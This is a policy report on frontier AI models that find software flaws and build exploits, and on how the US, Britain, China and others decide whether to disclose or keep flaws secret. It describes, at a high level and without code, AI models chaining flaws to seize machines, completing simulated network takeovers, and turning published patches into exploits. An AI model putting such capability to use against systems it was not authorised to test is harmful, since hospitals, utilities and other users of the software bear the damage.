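# Frontier AI and software exploits as strategic assets of the state

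## Software flaws, exploits and the models that find them

States spy on and sometimes attack one another through errors in ordinary software. Such an error, called a *vulnerability* or flaw, lets someone make a program or device do what its owner does not want. An *exploit* is working code, or a method, that takes advantage of a flaw. For decades intelligence agencies, police forces and militaries have searched for flaws or bought them, and have kept some secret so that the makers could not fix them. In 2026 governments began to treat the artificial intelligence (AI) models that find flaws and write exploits in much the same way. Both exploits and these models have become strategic assets, meaning that states seek to control their use and transfer and prevent their theft because national security depends on them.

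Countries run much of the same software, so a flaw in a common operating system exposes both a foreign ministry abroad and a hospital at home, and one patch protects both. A government that keeps a flaw secret to use it leaves its own citizens open to anyone else who finds it.

### From coding error to patch

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, used in firewalls and other critical equipment. An error introduced into its code in the late 1990s let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. The error remained for about 27 years, until Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model from the US developer Anthropic, found it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents the flaw as one of the model's first notable finds.

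Nobody can keep an error secret before someone knows of it. A software maker can at most hide the source code, which makes errors harder to spot. OpenBSD's code is public, so any agency or criminal could have read the faulty lines during all those years and seen what was wrong.

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the maker, sell the knowledge or keep it to themselves. Until the maker learns of the flaw, it is a *zero-day*, which means that no patch exists and defenders do not know what to look for. Secrecy is most valuable to an attacker during this period.

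A flaw is of little use to a spy without an exploit, and exploits differ in what they let an attacker do. The OpenBSD flaw only allowed a crash, which could help someone knock out a firewall but not read the traffic behind it. Mythos Preview also chained several flaws in Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. An intelligence agency would value that far more. Each use of an exploit risks exposing it, because a victim who records the attack may be able to reconstruct the method. Agencies therefore have reason to save their best exploits for important targets.

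Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw privately to the system's maintainers. This is *coordinated disclosure*, in which secrecy helps the defender because the finder stays silent while the maker writes a patch. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. For flaws that still lacked a fix, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it lets the company prove later what it knew and when.

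A flaw can still be exploited after a patch is published, because anyone can compare the corrected code with the old code and work out what the error was. This has become cheap. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

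The last step is installing the update, which is up to each machine's owner. Some owners do this within hours and others never do, so an exploit loses its value one machine at a time. A publicly known flaw can work as well as a secret one against a target that neglects its updates.

### One agency with two missions

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications for the United States, often by breaking into foreign systems. It is also responsible for protecting the networks that carry the country's classified and military information. Britain has a similar arrangement. Its defensive body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

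Governments paired codemaking with codebreaking before computers existed, because both take the same mathematics and they found it wasteful to maintain two groups of people with one rare skill. The same reasoning applies to software, since someone who can break into a router is well placed to advise on securing it. Spying on foreign hackers also yields warnings for defenders at home.

Doing both offensive and defensive work creates a conflict of interest inside one organisation. If the NSA had found the OpenBSD flaw in 2010, its defenders would have wanted to tell the maintainers, because American firewalls ran the same code, while its attackers might have wanted to use the flaw to switch off someone else's firewalls. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the defensive work into a separate agency, but the government kept the two together. France instead gave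 the defensive work to ANSSI, an agency separate from its intelligence services. Separation changes who argues for each side of an *equities decision*, the choice between telling the maker about a flaw and keeping it secret, but the government still has to make that choice.

### What changed in April 2026

Until recently, the supply of exploits depended on a small number of very skilled people. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was then a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence, and Anthropic had not trained it for hacking. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. According to the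 paper, the model needs only a short instruction and access to a program. It reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit.

Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could use it for defence, in a programme that it named Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners, Anthropic itself among them, were:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which run much of the world's cloud computing
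- Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software

More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million worth of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. IBM joined in May. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began extending the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Mosk reports that these are in more than 15 countries. In October Anthropic merged the programme into a three-tier access system for vetted security professionals.

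All the launch partners were headquartered in the United States. Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Mosk compares the effect to an export control, except that a private company set the restriction. Anthropic described the matter as one of national security and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

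### How large the jump was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its own claims, so tests by Britain's AI Security Institute are stronger evidence. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025.

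Such exercises test one skill at a time. The institute's second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that, within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, on which the first version had got stuck.

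No defenders watched the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in real software in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

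Outsiders could not check most of this, because publishing the details would have put users at risk. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is a better guide to how reliable such counts are. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the rating. So nearly four in ten of the findings they examined were either less serious than rated or not flaws at all. Even if the partners' total is reduced by the same proportion, more than 6,000 serious flaws remain. Fixing flaws was much slower than finding them. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then, 75 had patches, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

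It is harder to say how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates two abilities that Anthropic's announcement had conflated. Discovery is finding a weakness in code, and exploit development is constructing the precise input that uses a known weakness to cause a crash or take control of the machine.

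The review found a clear jump in models' ability to develop exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The evidence on discovery was less clear. Recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI pointed to curl, a data-transfer library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla's tenfold increase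 suggests that the model did improve discovery, but unless Mozilla searched both versions equally hard, the increase may partly reflect a difference in effort. Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

If many models can find software flaws, many defenders can find them too, so a state can rely less on a flaw staying secret. An agency that wants to break into systems also needs the ability to turn a flaw into a dependable exploit, which was scarcer in mid-2026 than the ability to find one.

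### Capability in December 2026

Newer models have since passed Mythos Preview's April results. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the institute's most difficult simulated network so far, which has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also lists three caveats: no security team was watching, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public version. The last caveat matters less for governments than for criminals,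 because a developer may agree to give a government a version with fewer safeguards.

These models still have room to improve. The testing company Irregular has models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard"-tier challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the "elite" tier.

Real-world attacks have lagged behind the tests. At the start of November, British officials described a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and attributed the falling cost of these attacks partly to cheap, capable open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise'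 in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, but faster and more persistently than before.

Those open models are *open-weight* models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag behind the best closed models at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model in this field. The two studies used different tests and models, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

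A single benchmark can make the gap look smaller than it is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten the leading US models on CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers too close to solved to distinguish the best models. On ExploitBench, which requires working exploits, GLM-5.3 trailed both Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the lag stays at about half a year, then by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as the ones that beat Zero Energy.

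### The exploit and the model as assets

An exploit works against particular versions of a particular product, and it is valuable because others don't know about it. The state that holds it may be the only party that knows it exists. A single patch or careless use can destroy most of its value.

A model that produces exploits stays useful even after every flaw it has found is patched, because it can search other programs or new versions of the same ones. It also stays useful if its existence is public. A company usually owns the model and can decide who uses it and monitor what they do, but only while the weights stay private. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

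The model also affects what exploits are worth. Mosk estimates that companies with Glasswing access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese companies without it. Any of those flaws could have been one that an intelligence agency was keeping for itself.

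## How governments decide whether to keep a flaw secret

The United States has published more than most countries about how it decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw that the government has found. About ten departments and agencies make the decision together under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP), a White House policy, very little of which is law. Britain, Canada and Australia have published shorter accounts of similar procedures.

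### How the American process developed

At first the NSA made these choices alone. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell the makers. Officials worked out a government-wide procedure in 2008 and 2009, and a classified charter took effect in February 2010, but agencies mostly did not follow it for three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, is quoted in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* as saying that the NSA reviewed the flaws it held internally, but cases did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy.

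The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that many websites used to encrypt traffic. After researchers disclosed it in April 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. The NSC said that officials should disclose them unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need", according to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014). In *Heartbleed*, published two weeks later, Daniel (2014) listed nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed to keep a flaw secret.

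The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a redacted charter in January 2016. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in decisions and that nobody had to report the results to Congress. Pressure grew after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. In November 2017, the Trump administration published a revised charter, which put the NSC in charge and made disclosure the default unless there was a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

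Some members of Congress wanted to put the review process into law. In May 2017 Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Ron Johnson, a Republican, introduced the PATCH Act (Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act). It would have created a review board chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department is responsible for civilian cyber defence, and required regular reports to Congress. The bill never became law. In December 2019 Congress passed a much narrower requirement to report annual figures, which is still the only part of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in statute.

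A president can therefore change everything else, as long as the administration notifies the congressional intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them.

### From submission to decision

Under the 2017 charter, an agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government learned of it after the first charter took effect in February 2010. A flaw counts as publicly known if its maker knows about it or anyone has published the details. Badly configured equipment doesn't qualify, even if a spy could get in through it.

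The process then runs as follows:

1. The agency sends the VEP secretariat, which the NSA runs, a description of the flaw, the products affected and a recommendation to disclose or restrict.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
4. An agency that objects has seven business days to seek agreement with the submitting agency and the secretariat.
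5. If they cannot agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board. The board meets monthly, or sooner if the matter is urgent, and votes if its members cannot reach consensus.
6. An agency that disputes the vote can contest it, which takes the case up to the NSC.

The board includes the CIA, ODNI, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA's offensive and defensive sides and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Treasury and Energy have reason to think about banks and the power grid, but software makers and the public have no seat.

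If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the submitting agency tells the maker, preferably within seven business days, and follows up on the fix. If the maker is too slow, the government can take other steps to protect users. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year until it chooses disclosure or the flaw becomes public. It can reconsider sooner if an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. Under the 2010 charter, members in that case had one business day to decide whether to disclose.

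The board also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can warn selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means". Zero Day notes that the charter does not explain this phrase.

### Flaws that never reach the board

Some flaws are exempt from review because an agency bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign agency under a memorandum of understanding. The agency must still report each exempt flaw to the review board's chair, and the board's members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded.

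The exemption for foreign partners is easier to defend. Britain would share less with the NSA if an American board could disclose a flaw that a British operation depended on. The British may also have already weighed the risks of keeping the flaw secret.

The exemption for purchases is much harder to justify. As Zero Day explains, a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. So the government can skip the review in the cases where it has most reason to think someone else holds the flaw. It could insist on the right to disclose whatever it buys, but it would presumably pay more and some sellers would refuse.

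An agency can also buy the use of an exploit without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the method to the VEP because it had not bought the technical details.

### One flaw put through the criteria

The 2017 charter groups its criteria under four headings: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and military operations; relations with industry; and relations with other countries. The last two cover the damage if others learn that the government knew of a flaw and said nothing. The charter gives no weights or scoring formula. Daniel's nine questions cover the first two headings in plainer language, and an invented case shows how they work.

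Suppose an NSA researcher finds a flaw in a remote-access gateway, the device through which employees log in to an office network from home. Anyone on the internet can use the flaw to take control of the device without a password. An American company makes the gateway, and its customers include hospitals, water utilities and a foreign institute that designs missiles.

| Question | Answer in this case | Favours |
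|---|---|---|
| How widely do critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems use the product? | Widely, including in hospitals and water utilities | Disclosure |
| Is the risk significant without a patch? | Yes, since an attacker needs no password | Disclosure |
| How much harm could a hostile state or criminals do? | They could shut down many hospitals at once | Disclosure |
| Would the government know if someone else were exploiting it? | Probably not, because the gateway keeps few records | Disclosure |
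| How badly does the government need the intelligence? | Badly, because a missile test is near | Retention |
| Are there other ways to get it? | An informant, who is slower and sees less | Retention, weakly |
| Could agencies use the flaw briefly and then disclose it? | Yes, a few weeks would be enough to copy the files | Delay |
| How likely is someone else to find it? | Likely, as AI models already find similar errors | Disclosure |
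| Can the maker fix it? | Yes, in about two weeks | Disclosure |

Most of the answers favour disclosure, but the board doesn't decide by counting them, and a serious enough missile threat could outweigh them all. In practice, the members would probably argue about delaying disclosure. The NSA would ask for a few weeks to use the flaw, and Homeland Security would reply that nobody could tell whether hospitals were safe in the meantime. I expect a board that followed its own presumption in favour of disclosure would disclose the flaw at once or after using it very briefly.

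The procedure itself can also take about eight weeks, if the agencies use all the time allowed before the case reaches the board, wait a month for a meeting, and then take seven business days to contact the maker. If the NSA is allowed to use the flaw while the case is open, that might be all the time it wanted.

Small changes to the facts would reverse the result. There would be little reason to give up the intelligence if only the foreign institute and its suppliers used the gateway. If the NSA had instead bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, the board might never consider the hospitals.

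Several of the answers are also guesses. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to estimate such risks. A company may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built that code into medical devices or banking machines, and the government usually knows less than the company.

### "Nobody but us"

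The NSA has its own test, called "nobody but us" or NOBUS, for whether a flaw is safe to keep secret. If the agency judges that only the United States can exploit a flaw, it sees little defensive benefit in patching it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of weak encryption that still takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to break. He saw no legal or ethical duty to fix such a weakness.

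The test is about who can *exploit* a flaw, which may be a smaller group than those who can find it. Besides computing power, the NSA's advantage may come from access to internet cables, legal power over American companies, or unusually skilled staff. Some of these advantages last longer than others, since a rival can train hackers in a few years but cannot easily move the world's cables. Money is a poor basis for the test, because anyone who can pay can buy a flaw that is for sale.

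An article in Lawfare describes a working rule for the test: an agency keeps a flaw secret while only its own side has it, and has it fixed as soon as there is any sign that someone else does. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, after realising that the Shadow Brokers had a copy. The rule works only if the agency notices in time that a rival has the flaw, which a competent rival will try to hide.

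AI has weakened NOBUS claims that depend on skill. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and that attackers can run them too. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, was explaining why confidential reports matter less to maintainers, but the point applies equally to flaws a spy agency keeps secret. Another Lawfare article describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to find bugs that Mythos had found. Provos is an expert and built software to direct the models, so his result doesn't prove that a novice could do the same, but it does suggest that an agency should no longer assume others won't find a flaw because its own staff struggled to find it. Flaws that also require rare access or enormous computing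 power are less affected.

### What the published figures leave out

For years the only official figure was the percentage of reviewed flaws that the government disclosed. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The other 9% included some that makers had fixed before the agency notified them. Other officials later said that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Neither figure came with a total, so 90% could have meant nine flaws out of ten or 900 out of 1,000. The figures also didn't show how severe the retained flaws were, or whether agencies had used the disclosed ones before disclosing them.

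The first count covers fiscal year 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the government had reconsidered from earlier years. The one-page document gives no number for flaws retained, reviewed or exempt from review. Congress had also asked how many of the disclosed flaws makers had patched, and ODNI replied that the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. That is strange, since the charter expects agencies to follow up on fixes.

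If the government disclosed 90% of new submissions in 2023, the count implies that it kept only about three. That is consistent with Healey's 2016 estimate that the government kept a single-digit number each year and held dozens in total. But nobody has confirmed the 90% rate for 2023. The ten reconsidered flaws show that the government held at least ten at the start of the year, and no public information shows how long it had held them or why it reversed its decisions.

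The law called for public appendices going back to 2018, but when Zero Day reported on the 2023 appendix in early 2025, that appendix was the only one available. Senator Ron Wyden had published it. The congressional intelligence committees receive more figures in a classified report. Wyden's office said even this was too little for proper oversight, and complained that the public doesn't know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

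### Britain's Equities Process

Britain published its procedure a year after the revised American charter. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) acknowledged that they did not disclose every flaw they found. Britain's test for keeping a flaw secret is almost the same as the American one. According to *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), GCHQ decides whether there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit" in keeping the flaw. The Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees the state's surveillance powers.

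Britain and the United States differ more in who decides. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes three British bodies. A technical panel of intelligence specialists assesses the flaw. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, then considers the case, with members from other departments as needed. A committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive supervises the process and advises on difficult cases. SecurityWeek notes that the chief executive makes the final decision, whereas the American board votes. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* explains that GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months.

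The head of Britain's defensive agency, the NCSC, decides, which looks better for defence than the American arrangement, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which wants to use the flaws. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in its response, *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, that nearly all the people deciding came from intelligence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the link to GCHQ. He argued that the intelligence agencies would look for flaws anyway, and that a separate NCSC would see fewer of them and have less influence over what happened to them. This is a good argument for including defenders in the decision, but it doesn't show that outsiders should be excluded.

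Britain has one clear advantage in that an independent official inspects its process. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner began the inspections at GCHQ's request, and regulations made them a legal duty in December 2022. After the first inspections, the Commissioner's office (IPCO) found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned whether it was assessing their combined risk over time. That concern applies to any country that decides case by case. Each of 30 retained flaws might look like an acceptable risk, even though the chance that a rival finds at least one of them is high.

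Canada and Australia also disclose flaws by default. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, must set a time limit whenever it keeps a flaw secret and review the decision within twelve months, according to its *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*. Australia's agency, ASD, makes an exception when a flaw offers a "novel opportunity" for foreign intelligence, according to its *Responsible release principles*.

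### The arguments for and against keeping flaws

Officials defend keeping flaws secret mainly by citing the intelligence it yields. Daniel wrote that disclosing a flaw can lose the government a chance to stop a terrorist attack or the theft of trade secrets, or to discover worse flaws that hackers are already using. Rob Joyce, the White House official who led the 2017 revision, made a similar case. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on the need to watch "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". These claims are plausible, but outsiders can rarely check them because the government also keeps its successes secret.

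Police have a different reason to want exploits, since encryption prevents them from reading many suspects' messages. Some governments have responded by asking phone makers to build in a way around it, which would weaken every phone. With a warrant and an exploit, police can instead break into one suspect's phone through a flaw that already exists. This is often called lawful hacking, and I think it is the best argument outside intelligence work for keeping a flaw secret. But it also gives police a reason to want the flaw left unfixed in everyone else's phone.

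Governments can also use exploits instead of bombs. Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, used four zero-days and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant without any known deaths. An air strike would probably have killed people and might have started a war. But the worm spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, and criminals later reused one of the flaws it exploited.

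The strongest objection to keeping a flaw secret is that the people who bear the risk have no say in the decision. The hospitals in the gateway example can't take precautions against a flaw they have never heard of, and if criminals break in, the hospitals may never learn that the government could have warned them. The officials who decide can see the intelligence they would lose by disclosing the flaw, while the harm to others is uncertain and spread over many victims. This biases decisions towards secrecy even if everyone acts in good faith. Yearly reviews don't remove the bias, because the agency using the flaw can cite new successes each time. Thieves may also steal an agency's exploits, which would give attackers working tools as well as the flaws.

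Few people on either side want a government to keep every flaw secret or disclose every one. Daniel himself wrote that a "huge stockpile" would be against the national interest. The disagreement is mostly about how many flaws to keep secret and whom to trust with that decision. Much of it depends on how often someone else finds a flaw that a government is keeping.

A process built for dozens of flaws a year may also be unable to handle the number that AI can find. Anthropic's Glasswing partners reported over 250 times as many serious flaws in about a month as the US government disclosed through the VEP in all of 2023. If agencies search with similar models, a board that meets monthly cannot debate each result. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the coming increase.

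The VEP also covers only flaws that the government knows about. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, deals with assessing the cyber abilities of AI models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, points out that the order sets no route for disclosing the flaws those models find. An American company whose model finds a zero-day can generally choose whom to tell first, whereas China requires makers to report flaws in their products to the state.

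## Laws that send newly found flaws to the state

Staff and budget limit how many flaws an intelligence agency can find or buy. A government can get many more by requiring software makers to report the flaws they learn of. China has required this since September 2021. The European Union has done so since September 2026, but only for flaws that attackers are already using.

What a government gains from a report depends mostly on when it arrives. An attacker can still use a flaw after the maker learns of it, until users install a patch. A report that arrives in this period can help a government warn its own hospitals and banks or break into those of another country.

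### China's two-day rule

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued China's rules in July 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by Duan and Xie, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, sets out what the rules require of each group.

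A company that makes hardware or software must check and fix any flaw it learns of in its products, and report it to MIIT's online platform within two days. If the flaw lies in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier too. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $77,000 in 2021), and the manager in charge faces one of up to 100,000 yuan.

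Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the two-day deadline also binds network operators, such as telecoms companies. Duan and Xie list only a duty for operators to verify and repair flaws. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the deadline covers operators too. If the guide is right, MIIT could learn of flaws in foreign software from Chinese customers even if the foreign maker reported nothing.

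The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report flaws to the state, and they restrict what else researchers can do with a flaw. Researchers may not publish it before the maker has acted, unless they first ask the maker, MIIT and the police ministry for an assessment. Researchers also may not release tools for exploiting the flaw or exaggerate how dangerous it is. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish. They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. A researcher who wants the flaw fixed therefore has to tell the maker, which then has two days to tell MIIT.

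Some of this resembles coordinated disclosure, but the Chinese government receives the report while the maker is still working on the fix. The security company Mandiant found that makers took about nine days to patch a flaw in 2018 and 2019, which would give the government a lead of about a week. When a maker takes the customary 90 days, the lead is nearly three months.

China's Foreign Ministry says the rules exist to prevent leaks. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that they "explicitly support" giving information directly to makers, including foreign ones. The text of the rules does support this, but the main complaint is about who else receives the information. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris warned that Western bug bounty platforms, which pay researchers for flaws, might have to hand over reports from Chinese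 researchers within two days. She was more worried that other countries would copy the requirement and build up stores of unpatched flaws that their enemies could steal.

### From the industry ministry to the intelligence service

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) conducts most of China's cyberespionage abroad, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The two-day rule doesn't require anyone to report to the MSS. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, explains how the reports could still reach it.

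The researchers read the rules alongside government procurement records, the help pages of MIIT's platform and the membership lists of China's flaw databases. They could not see the flaw reports. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use the platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

The rules require MIIT to share what it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database, which gives partner organisations early access to flaws so that they can protect their customers. The partners include:

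- the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have linked to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence

In an interview with The World (2024), Dakota Cary, who co-wrote the study, compared the system to one in which companies had to report flaws to CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, and the CIA and NSA then became partners in CISA's database.

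The MSS also has a more direct source of flaws, which is older than the 2021 rules. It runs a separate flaw database, which had 151 Chinese security companies as members in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for every member and calculated that the companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. These totals are quotas, not counts of what the companies delivered. A company could fill most of its quota with minor flaws, and the public database doesn't show which company supplied which flaw.

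### How much of the path is documented

The published rules set out the reporting duty and MIIT's duty to share, and CNCERT/CC's partner list includes the MSS office. Nobody outside the system has shown that a maker reported a particular unpatched flaw to MIIT, that the MSS then received it, and that it was used in an attack. It is unclear how soon MIIT passes reports on, or whether every partner can see every report. A partner that received a report only after the flaw was patched would gain much less from it.

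Cary and Del Rosso judge that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws in its own database for offensive use. They base this partly on the MSS's past behaviour. In 2017 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future found that the MSS's database was slower to publish severe flaws, and concluded that the MSS was probably passing them to its hackers first. The MSS later altered the records. This is good evidence of what the MSS does with flaws it holds, but it predates the two-day rule, so it can't show what the rule added.

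Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* reported that hacking groups based in China used more zero-days after the rule took effect, and called the increase a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data does not make a trend. Microsoft could also count only the attacks that someone detected, and Chinese hackers had other new sources of exploits.

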